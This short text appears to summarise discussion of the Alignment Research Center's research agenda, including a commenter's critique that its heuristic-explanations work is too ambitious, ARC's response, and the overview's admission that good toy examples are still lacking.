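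A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* thinks the ideas are good but too ambitious. The commenter would rather see ARC improve and test the assumptions behind existing interpretability methods than aim for a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since it began working on heuristic explanations. It has kept its aim, however, and in *Returning to ARC* its new executive director describes the agenda as "an ambitious bet".

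The Alignment Research Center overview acknowledges that the centre does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use a network's structure. Its author thinks finding good toy examples would be a major success, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".
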